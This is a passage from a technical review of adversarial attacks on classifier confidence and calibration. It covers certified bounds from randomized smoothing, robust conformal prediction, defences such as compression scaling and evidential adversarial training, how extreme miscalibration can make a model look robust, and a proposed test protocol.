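A perturbation with a norm of 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The ImageNet attacks described earlier, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255, can reach an $L_2$ norm of just over 3.0 on a 224-by-224 image. This certificate would therefore cover about one image in eight against those attacks.

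Adversarially training the base classifier later improved these figures. Of the adversarially trained networks that Emde and colleagues certified on 500 ImageNet images, the best reached 58% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at a radius of 3.0. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, still describes this kind of worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to certify smoothed classifiers.

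The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making the smoothed classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$ can leave the winning label with barely more than half of the votes. A practical system that takes a limited number of samples then can't tell which label is ahead, so it abstains. At the skin clinic, this would have the same effect as an underconfidence attack.

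### A guarantee for each confidence score

Votes don't show how confident the base classifier is. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-class problem in which 95% of the noisy copies get the same label. The certified radius is large, about $1.64\sigma$, but the base classifier might give that label a probability of only 0.51 on each of those copies. The paper also compares certified radii with softmax scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and finds very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low score, so a user can infer little about the network's confidence even from a proof that the label is stable.

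Kumar and colleagues therefore use the base classifier's average probability over the noisy copies as the confidence, instead of counting votes. Averaging can favour a different label from voting. Suppose 60% of the copies give class A a probability of 0.51 and the other 40% give class B a probability of 0.99. A wins the vote, but its average probability is 0.31.

Their simpler bound is the one given earlier for smoothed classifiers. It uses only the average and allows for an extreme base classifier that gives the label a probability of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Real scores usually vary much less, and the second bound takes advantage of this. Choose increasing score levels $s_1, \dots, s_n$, set $s_0 = 0$, and let $P_j$ be the probability that a noisy copy scores at least $s_j$. Then

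$$p(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

for every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm up to $R$. Each term treats "scores at least $s_j$" as a vote and works out how many of those votes an attacker could remove. A similar sum gives an upper limit.

Suppose half of a photograph's noisy copies score 0.95 and half score 0.75, so the confidence is 0.85. Under a perturbation of size $\sigma/2$, the simple bound allows the confidence to fall to 0.70. The second bound uses the fact that every copy scores at least 0.75. The attacker can reduce the share scoring 0.95 from 50% to no less than 31%, so the confidence stays above

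$$0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.31 = 0.81.$$

With the second bound, the clinic can be sure that the diagnosis will stay above its threshold of 0.8. (This ignores the sampling error in estimating the probabilities.)

The difference can be much larger. If every noisy copy scores 0.55, no perturbation can change the average, but the simple bound guarantees a confidence above 0.5 only up to about $0.13\sigma$. In practice, sampling error limits both bounds, because a sample of 100,000 copies could miss a few very low scores. At the sample size and error rate that Kumar and colleagues used, the guaranteed radius would be about $1.2\sigma$ with the second bound and $0.11\sigma$ with the simple one. In their experiments, the second bound also certified considerably more images. Emde and colleagues later computed upper and lower limits for 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the second bound gave narrower ranges throughout.

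Kumar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee calibration. If predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, a proof that the confidence will stay between 0.85 and 0.95 shows that it will remain too high.

### A guarantee for the Brier score

Emde and colleagues combine the certificates for labels and confidence scores to limit calibration error over a dataset. Their formula for the worst Brier score, given earlier, puts every right prediction at the bottom of its certified range and every wrong one at the top. Take two right predictions and one wrong one:

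| Prediction | Original confidence | Certified range | Worst for the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 |

The worst case is

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.55)^2 + 0.80^2}{3} = 0.334,$$

compared with 0.141 for the original scores. No choice of scores within the ranges gives a higher value, because each prediction contributes to the total separately.

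### Why calibration error is harder to bound

A prediction can move to another ECE bin when its confidence changes, and errors within a bin can cancel out. The confidences that maximize the Brier score therefore don't always maximize the ECE.

With two bins split at 0.5, all three predictions stay in the upper bin, so the ECE is one third of the difference between the number of correct predictions, 2, and the sum of the confidences. The original scores give an ECE of 0.083. The scores that are worst for the Brier score add up to 1.95 and give an ECE of only 0.017, because the underconfident correct predictions almost cancel the overconfident wrong one. Raising all three scores to their upper limits gives the maximum ECE, 0.217.

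With three equal bins, however, the scores that give the worst Brier score put the two right predictions in the middle bin and the wrong one in the top bin, where nothing cancels its error. The ECE is then 0.55, the highest possible value for these ranges.

An exact solution has to choose the scores and the bins together. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each prediction $n$ and bin $m$, the variable $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if the prediction is in the bin and 0 otherwise, and $p_{n,m}$ is the confidence it would have there. With $c_n$ again equal to 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the program maximises

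$$\frac{|G_1| + \dots + |G_M|}{N}, \qquad \text{where } G_m = \sum_{n} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - p_{n,m}).$$

Each prediction must be in exactly one bin. Its confidence must lie within both its certified range and the limits of that bin, so it can't enter a bin that its range doesn't reach. In the three-bin example, no prediction can enter the lowest bin.

Checking every way to assign predictions to bins is impossible for a large dataset. With 2,000 predictions and two possible bins for each, there are $2^{2000}$ assignments. Emde and colleagues instead use a method called ADMM, which first allows a prediction to be partly in several bins and gradually forces it into one. This takes less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins.

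The answer is only approximate, because the problem isn't convex and the search may miss the global maximum. If the search finds an ECE of 0.46, the confidence ranges allow at least 0.46, but a certificate would have to rule out anything higher. Emde and colleagues ran the search 16 times with different settings and kept the highest result to reduce the risk of missing worse cases. In an earlier comparison, ADMM found errors up to about 0.2 higher than another search method did, so using the other method alone would have made the classifier look considerably safer.

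The certified Brier score does give a proven upper bound on ECE. As shown earlier, ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, which can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. In the three-prediction example, the bound is 0.58, which is close to the true maximum with three bins (0.55) but far above the maximum with two (0.217).

### How strong are the guarantees?

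The table gives Emde and colleagues' results for two smoothed networks trained adversarially. The last column is the square root of the certified Brier score.

| Network | $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Certified Brier score | Approximate certified ECE | Proven ceiling on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 52.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.51 |
| | 0.20 | 50.2% | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.52 |
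| | 0.50 | 44.9% | 0.315 | 0.458 | 0.56 |
| | 1.00 | 37.2% | 0.465 | 0.646 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.05 | 42.8% | 0.197 | 0.132 | 0.44 |
| | 0.50 | 38.6% | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| | 1.00 | 35.8% | 0.271 | 0.380 | 0.52 |
| | 2.00 | 28.8% | 0.403 | 0.568 | 0.63 |
| | 3.00 | 21.8% | 0.663 | 0.809 | 0.81 |

The guarantees are useful only for small perturbations. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the ECE could be as high as 0.81, so the guarantee gives a user almost no protection. The approximate figure from the search nearly equals the proven ceiling at that radius, so the search can't have missed a much worse case. At a radius of 0.05, the approximate figure is 0.132 and the ceiling is 0.44, so a much worse case might exist that the search didn't find.

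Less smoothing gives better results at small radii but no guarantee at large ones. A CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.12$ had a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.05, with a certified Brier score of 0.091 and an approximate certified ECE of 0.111. At a radius of 0.50 it couldn't certify a single prediction. (Emde and colleagues report that further training against calibration attacks can improve certified calibration, especially at larger radii.)

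The Brier and ECE figures cover only predictions whose labels the method can certify at the given radius. They leave out predictions that an attacker might change, so they give only a partial picture of what a user would see under attack. Predictions that barely qualify may account for much of the damage. Emde and colleagues followed a fixed group of CIFAR-10 predictions that they could certify at every radius tested. That group's certified Brier score was much lower and stayed fairly stable at small and medium radii.

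This way of counting may also contribute to an apparent trade-off. The networks with higher certified accuracy tended to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse at large radii. Emde and colleagues suggest that wide margins between the top two classes help to certify labels but can make a network overconfident. Another possible reason is that a network that certifies more labels includes more borderline predictions in the average, which could make its calibration look worse than that of a network that certifies only its safest predictions.

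It is unclear how far the limits exceed the damage a real attacker could do. They assume that the attacker knows which predictions are right, perturbs every image, and always achieves the worst result consistent with the sampled scores. The calibration attacks in the same paper don't show how large the gap is, because they targeted networks without smoothing and used the $L_\infty$ norm. Sampling error could also make the limits understate the damage, but this uncertainty is smaller. With a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate, up to ten of 10,000 would be wrong on average.

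### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of limiting changes in a confidence score. It guarantees that the set will contain the true label at a chosen rate, called coverage, such as 90%. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses the split version, which needs labelled calibration examples that the network didn't see in training.

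One common score for an example is 1 minus the probability the network gives to its true label, so a high score means a poor fit. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included, so an image with probabilities of 0.5 for "truck", 0.35 for "car" and 0.15 for "ship" gets the set {truck, car}.

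The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, as long as the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The true label's score for the new image is then equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

An attack breaks this assumption because the attacker perturbs the new image but not the calibration images. The attacker doesn't have to change the top label. Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph "truck" with a probability of 0.32. The score is 0.68, so "truck" is in the set. If an attacker reduces the probability to 0.28 and every other class stays below that, the predicted label is still "truck", but the score rises to 0.72 and the set is empty. Gendler and colleagues found that coverage on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% under attack,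 against a target of 90%.

### Restoring coverage under attack

Gendler and colleagues restore coverage by raising the threshold. They average each label's score over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average. A perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of at most $\delta$ can raise the resulting score by at most $\delta/\sigma$, so they add $\delta/\sigma$ to the threshold. Since the original image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its true label falls within the original threshold at least 90% of the time. Whenever it does, the label also falls within the raised threshold after any perturbation within this limit, so coverage remains at least 90%.

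The drawback is larger sets. Suppose there are ten classes and the ordinary threshold admits labels with an average probability of at least 0.30. The table shows what happens when the threshold rises.

| $\delta/\sigma$ | Lowest average probability admitted | Most labels that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 10 |

These are maximums, and a network that gives nearly all its probability to one class can still return a single label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Gendler and colleagues describe the robust sets as only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. However, networks that performed poorly on noisy images often gave sets too large to be informative. More smoothing makes $\delta/\sigma$ smaller but also makes the images harder to classify.

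The proof by Gendler and colleagues also assumes exact averages, but in practice the method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. They left a bound on this error to future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) returned to the method. According to an overview of the field in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), work from 2024 found practical problems in the validity of smoothed conformal prediction and also made the sets more efficient.

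Newer methods differ mainly in how they limit the effect of a perturbation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can't change faster than a known rate, so it can calculate how far a label's score can move. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) surveys other methods, which either use software to verify the network's behaviour or train the network to give smaller robust sets.

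*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method that needs only one noisy copy of each image. Earlier smoothing methods ensure that if the set for the original image contains the true label, so does the robust set for the perturbed one. The single-sample method instead guarantees coverage on average over the random noise. If a noisy copy of the original image has a 96.3% chance of coverage, the bound for smoothed probabilities implies at least a 90% chance after a perturbation of size $\sigma/2$. For a perturbation of size $\sigma$, the chance on original images must be 98.9%. Robustness therefore requires a higher coverage target, which makes the sets larger, but the network doesn't have to run thousands of times. According to the paper, an attacker can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed.

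Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images as well. If the defender perturbs them exactly as the attacker perturbs new images, the two groups are exchangeable again. A real attacker may use another method or strength, but Qian and Xing found that coverage changes steadily with the strength of the calibration attack and can stay close to the target over a range of attacks on new images. They also found that adversarial training gave smaller prediction sets. Unlike a certificate, which covers every perturbation up to a stated size, this approach depends on how well the defender anticipates the attack.

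In some applications, a defender may be able to remove the attacker's influence on the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies network traffic, where an attacker can control some features of a connection. It proposes computing the score from a representation that the permitted changes don't alter, so the attack can't affect coverage. This would be much harder for photographs, because an attacker who can change every pixel can affect almost any feature a classifier uses.

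### Coverage is not calibrated confidence

Coverage of 90% is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't mean that each set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. Suppose the skin clinic uses conformal prediction on 100 patients. Sixty get a set with one diagnosis, 40 get a set with several, and 90 of the sets contain the correct diagnosis. All ten errors could be among the patients with a single diagnosis, and then only 50 of those 60 diagnoses (83%) would be right. If the clinic sent only the other 40 patients to a doctor, it would miss every error.

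Coverage can also be correct even when the prediction sets are useless. If a method returned all ten diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and an empty set for the rest, it would have exactly 90% coverage.

Coverage also does not show that the network's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every probability in both the calibration set and the new images would leave the prediction sets unchanged. But 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.5 would become 0.25, so the probabilities could hardly be calibrated both before and after the change.

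A robust coverage guarantee also does not limit the size of the prediction sets under attack. An attacker who makes several diagnoses look equally likely can enlarge a patient's set without removing the correct diagnosis. Coverage would stay at 90% or above, but the clinic would have to refer many patients whose diagnoses it could otherwise have accepted.

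## Which defences keep confidence reliable, and how should they be tested?

Several defences reduce the damage that a confidence attack does to calibration, but none has been shown to keep confidence useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Some adjust a network's scores after training, and others change the training itself. Both kinds are easy to overrate, because a defence can make an attacker's search fail without making the network more stable.

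### Adjusting the scores after training

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, can correct confidence scores that are generally too high or too low. But a maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, so any temperature change that improves calibration for one group worsens it for the other.

Obadinma and colleagues ran the black-box form of this attack against a range of defences. The table gives the ECE for ResNet-50 in the first four columns of figures and for a Vision Transformer (ViT) in the last two. The last row, which is calculated rather than taken from a published result, shows the ECE the undefended network would have if it assigned a confidence of 1 to every prediction.

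| Defence | CIFAR-100, before attack | CIFAR-100, after | Caltech-101, after | GTSRB, after | ViT, CIFAR-100, after | ViT, Caltech-101, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.272 |
| Splines | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.405 | 0.071 |
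| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.229 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.316 |
| Confidence of 1 for everything | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.039 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ResNet-50's calibration on clean images but made it slightly worse under attack. The undefended network was overconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was probably above 1, which lowers every confidence score. Suppose an attack makes two of a hundred classes tie, with logits 8 above all the others, so that the confidence is 0.49. At a temperature of 1.5, the other 98 classes gain probability and the confidence falls to 0.40, even further below 1, the accuracy of the correct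 predictions.

Multi-domain temperature scaling fits one temperature to each of three groups: clean images, images from an underconfidence attack and images from an overconfidence attack. A regression then predicts the best temperature for each new image from its internal features. Although the method is fitted partly on attacked images, it did little better than ordinary temperature scaling. The features may not show clearly enough which kind of attack, if any, an image has undergone.

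Splines replace each confidence score with a value from a smooth curve fitted to clean data. They gave the highest ECE on ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 but worked much better on Caltech-101 and GTSRB, possibly because the ResNets for those two datasets are right about 97% of the time. Even their less confident predictions are mostly right on clean images, so the fitted curve raises low scores, which happens to undo part of the attack.

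AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) slightly alters the logits to mislead attackers who search by querying the scores. If a change lowers the true confidence but the altered output shows an increase, the attacker discards the change and searches elsewhere. AAA reduced ECE under attack to 0.225 on CIFAR-100, but the test used the kind of search that AAA was built to mislead. An attacker who knew the network's weights, or who prepared the perturbations on a similar network, would not have to rely on those scores. AAA also worsened the ViT's calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images, where ECE rose from 0.064 without the defence to 0.106 with it.

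### Compression scaling

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed to defend against calibration attacks, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of their six combinations of network and dataset. Its lead over AAA on CIFAR-100 is too small to mean much, since the test used only 500 images.

The method assumes that an accurate classifier normally has high confidence and that attacks do most of their harm by lowering it. It therefore moves scores back up. It divides the scale into bins and maps each bin $b$ to a narrower bin $b'$ nearer the top:

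$$p' = b'_{\min} + \frac{p - b_{\min}}{\text{width}(b)} \cdot \text{width}(b')$$

It then finds the temperature that produces each image's new score, which leaves the label unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues mostly used the top three or four of 15 bins as the target, so the new scores start at about 0.8 or 0.73.

A version with one bin shows the weakness. It maps the whole scale from 0 to 1 onto the range from 0.8 to 1, using the formula $p' = 0.8 + 0.2p$. After an attacker swaps the scores of the ten predictions, the eight right ones have a confidence of 0.4 and the two wrong ones have 0.9. The table compares three ways of handling these predictions at the skin clinic, which accepts diagnoses with a confidence of 0.8 or more.

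| | No defence | One-bin compression | Constant score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Compression more than halves the ECE, but the wrong diagnoses still have the highest scores, and no patient is referred to a doctor. Even without an attack, compression raises the score for each wrong diagnosis from 0.4 to 0.88, so the clinic would accept errors that it used to refer.

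Obadinma and colleagues suggest rejecting a fixed share of images, those with the lowest confidence scores, instead of using a fixed threshold. This works only if wrong predictions still tend to have lower scores than right ones under attack. They expect attacks to leave much of this order unchanged, because an attacker needs many queries to raise confidence, so wrong predictions are unlikely to reach very high scores.

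Their own results for the undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 contradict this. The overconfidence attack raised average confidence to 0.996. Since 11.9% of predictions were wrong, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.96. The maximum miscalibration attack treats wrong predictions the same way and produced an overall average of 0.502, so the right predictions averaged only about 0.44. Wrong predictions therefore had higher average confidence than right ones, and compression can't reverse that order.

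The comparison used the same attack on every defence, not one designed around compression scaling. An attacker who knew of the defence couldn't raise the ECE very far. If every score lies between a floor $a$ and 1, the limit on ECE is

$$\text{ECE} \le q(1-a) + (1-q) = 1 - qa,$$

which is the earlier limit of $1 - q/K$ with a higher floor. For an accuracy of 0.88 and a floor of 0.8, it is 0.30. Such an attacker would do better to aim at the ranking of predictions, which compression leaves open to attack.

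Raising the floor to 1 lowers the limit to $1 - q$. The last row of the table of defences shows this case, in which a classifier that is certain of everything has a lower ECE under attack than any of the real defences. A constant score equal to the accuracy would have an ECE of zero before and after any fixed-label attack. Low calibration error under attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless its scores also help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

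### Training on calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues also tried to make the network itself more stable. Their method, calibration attack adversarial training, runs an underconfidence attack and an overconfidence attack on each batch of training images, then adds the losses on the two sets of perturbed images. The attacks keep the predicted labels fixed, so the network learns to give the right label for images that distort its confidence.

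Training on calibration attacks did worse under attack than ordinary adversarial training in all five combinations shown in the table, but it reduced clean accuracy less. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 was right on 88.1% of images without a defence, 84.2% after training on calibration attacks and 79.0% after ordinary adversarial training. The figures for the ViT were 93.5%, 92.2% and 88.6%.

This doesn't prove that training on label attacks is better, because the ordinary method trained on perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel value, while the calibration attacks were limited to 0.05. The calibration attacks used in training were also the white-box kind, which was much weaker on CIFAR-100. Training on stronger calibration attacks of equal size might give a different result.

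According to Obadinma and colleagues, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) teaches a network to give adversarial images low confidence, so that a threshold can filter them out. This could help against label attacks, under which an adversarially trained network is often wrong but about as confident as before. It offers less protection against an attacker who wants low confidence. At the clinic, tampered photographs would go to a doctor, which is safe for the patients but creates the extra work that an underconfidence attack is meant to cause. Obadinma and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison, so their results don't show how well it would withstand calibration attacks.

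### Training on the worst calibration error

The adversarial calibration training of Emde and colleagues chooses each perturbation to maximise a measure of calibration error, then trains the network to give the right label on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L_{\text{calibration}}$$

One version uses the Brier score for $L_{\text{calibration}}$. The other uses the approximate worst-case ECE, which depends on a whole batch of images because their scores are grouped into bins. The second version took only about 3% longer to train than standard adversarial training for smoothed networks. Neither objective requires the predicted label to stay fixed. A perturbation that makes the network confidently wrong gives a very high Brier score, so the training images may include many successful label attacks.

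Emde and colleagues used the method to fine-tune smoothed networks that had already been adversarially trained. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error, in percent, on CIFAR-10 for networks whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the best.

| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training only | Fine-tuning with Brier score | Fine-tuning with calibration error |
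|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36 | 52.13 | 47.08 |

Fine-tuning makes little difference at small radii, where the guarantees are most useful. At a radius of 1.00 it lowers the error by up to nine points, but a limit of 47% is still very weak. Emde and colleagues also found consistent gains on three other small-image datasets, but changes of only 1 to 2% on ImageNet.

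The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tried 16 settings for each starting network and reported the best results. But they also report that further ordinary adversarial training could not match its calibration, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The figures are limits for smoothed networks, not measurements of an actual attack, and a network without smoothing might respond differently.

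### Evidential adversarial training

Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) is the method that Sournac and colleagues proposed to protect the ranking of predictions. Its network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, from which it forms a Dirichlet distribution with

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}.$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest average probability $\bar p_k$, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of these averages. The total $S$ doesn't affect that score, so any benefit for selective prediction must come from how the Dirichlet output changes training.

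Training has an attack step and a learning step. The attack uses PGD to find a perturbation that changes the logarithms $\eta_k = \log \alpha_k$ as much as possible. It therefore targets the evidence and not just the label. The learning step then minimises

$$L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta^{\text{adv}}).$$

The first term applies to the clean image. Its main part equals $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$, the usual cross-entropy loss for the average probabilities, and a further penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes. The second term, the alignment loss, measures the difference between the clean and attacked outputs using the same divergence as IKL-AT, an existing method in the benchmark.

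Because the alignment uses logarithms, it covers both the probabilities and the total evidence. If no $\eta_k$ changes by more than 0.1, the total changes by at most about 11%, and an average probability of 0.80 can't fall below 0.65. Training doesn't guarantee that $\eta_k$ will stay within any such limit on new images, so these bounds are not a certificate.

EV-AT had the best overall results in the benchmark. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and four ways of varying the training images, its accuracy was 71.84% and its AUGRC was 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. With basic image variation, EV-AT reached 88.2% accuracy on clean images, while the other adversarially trained networks reached about 85%. The benchmark has no network with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how EV-AT's clean accuracy compares with that of an undefended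 network.

Splitting AUGRC into the parts due to errors and to ranking helps explain the gain. With basic variation under AutoAttack, ranking contributes about 0.7 points to EV-AT's AUGRC of 10.7, close to the 0.6 for standard adversarial training (AT) and well below the 1.7 for IKL-AT. EV-AT thus ranks predictions about as well as AT but makes fewer errors. On clean images, its AUROC works out at about 0.86, compared with 0.87 for AT and 0.81 for IKL-AT.

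This result complicates the earlier explanation of poor rankings, because EV-AT penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, as TRADES and IKL-AT do, yet its ranking is much better than theirs. Sournac and colleagues describe EV-AT as pushing attacked images towards higher entropy, but neither its alignment loss nor the penalty in TRADES does this directly. The better ranking may come from EV-AT's penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

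Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, partly test such explanations. The next table shows the average of clean and AutoAttack results for the large network, trained with AugMix.

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| Training attack targets cross-entropy, not evidence | 71.26% | 6.38 |
| Cross-entropy loss on clean images | 69.56% | 7.88 |
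| No perturbation of the network's weights | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| Alignment of $\alpha$, not its logarithm | 67.32% | 10.26 |
| Alignment of average probabilities | 64.64% | 10.43 |
| No alignment loss | 20.11% | 37.67 |

Aligning the logarithms and using the evidential loss on clean images matter much more for the uncertainty scores than the attack on evidence. That attack is not the source of the better scores, since replacing it with an ordinary cross-entropy attack improves (lowers) the AUGRC further and barely changes accuracy.

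EV-AT also needs weight perturbation. Without it, EV-AT's AUGRC is 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 that AT achieves with the same image variation. Adding weight perturbation to AT raises AT's AUGRC to 8.41, so the gain seems to come from combining weight perturbation with the rest of EV-AT.

Without the alignment loss, average accuracy is 20.11%, so clean accuracy can't have been above about 40%. Training had largely failed even on clean images. This result shows that the remaining parts don't work alone, but it exaggerates how much the alignment loss contributes to robustness.

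Sournac and colleagues found the same advantage over IKL-AT under longer PGD attacks and $L_2$ perturbations. However, these attacks are all designed to change the predicted label. An attack could instead keep the label fixed while raising the entropy of EV-AT's correct predictions and lowering the entropy of its incorrect ones.

### How extreme confidence can make a network look robust

An attack can fail because the network is stable or because the attacker can't use its scores to find an effective perturbation. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second case with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*.

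Consider a two-class prediction with a logit margin $m$ and a temperature $T$. Its confidence and the slope that an attacker would follow are

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}.$$

With a temperature of $T = 0.1$ and a margin of 6, the confidence differs from 1 by less than $10^{-26}$. If an attacker finds a change that halves the margin, the difference is still less than $10^{-12}$. Both scores round to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, so the attacker sees no progress and may discard a change that brought the label halfway to flipping. A very high temperature also hides progress, because every score is then almost equal to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Black-box attacks that use the scores to choose their next step have the same problem as gradient attacks.

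Raina and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. They used four standard attacks that replace words or alter characters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of DeBERTa, a text transformer.

| Version of the model | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
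| Same model, very high temperature | 88.96 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Same model, very low temperature | 88.96 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| PGD adversarial training | 88.24 | 33.65 | 19.92 | 26.70 | 26.05 |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.59 | 39.94 | 58.02 | 64.45 | 67.02 |

The first three rows describe the same model at different temperatures, so its true robustness is the same in all three. Yet a low temperature roughly triples its measured accuracy under TextFooler and PWWS, to well above the accuracy achieved with adversarial training.

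The last row shows that this can happen by accident. Normalising the gradients during training pushed the model's average confidence above 99.9%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy under attack would have concluded that this form of adversarial training worked extremely well.

Robustness tests should let the attacker choose the temperature. An adversarial text that changes the label at one temperature changes it at every other, so the attacker can search at a temperature that spreads the scores out, then use the resulting text against the original model. Raina and colleagues report that simple recalibration removed most of the apparent robustness, and that searching for the best attack temperature practically eliminated it. They also found that a higher temperature during training, which changes the weights, can bring real gains in robustness. The attacker needs the logits or very precise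 probabilities, because a score already rounded to 1 can't be rescaled.

Confidence defences are also hard to test, because a low ECE after a failed search for adversarial perturbations is weak evidence that a better search would also fail. This is a particular problem for defences such as AAA, which work by disrupting the search.

### A test protocol

These results suggest a sequence of tests for any defence that claims to keep confidence reliable.

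1. Measure accuracy, calibration and ranking on clean images, for the defended network and the undefended one. Recalibrate both on the same held-out data, and include a constant score as a baseline. A defence should at least beat that baseline on ranking and Brier score.
2. Run label attacks. AutoAttack is useful for accuracy, but it should be accompanied by an attack such as PGD that also perturbs images whose labels it can't change. The attacker should be free to try several temperatures.
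3. Run confidence attacks that lower all scores, raise all scores, and lower right ones while raising wrong ones. Check every label separately, since equal accuracy can hide changed predictions.
4. Attack the defence itself. For a method that adjusts scores after training, the attacker should work on the original logits, and the tester should then apply the adjustment to the perturbed images. For EV-AT, the attacker should target the entropy that decides which predictions to accept.
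5. Combine the attacks. For each right prediction, keep the lowest confidence that any fixed-label attack found, and for each wrong one keep the highest. This gives the worst Brier score available from those attacks. ECE needs a separate search, because errors within a bin can cancel.
6. Report accuracy, calibration and ranking separately at several perturbation sizes, along with the error rate among accepted predictions at a threshold chosen on clean data.

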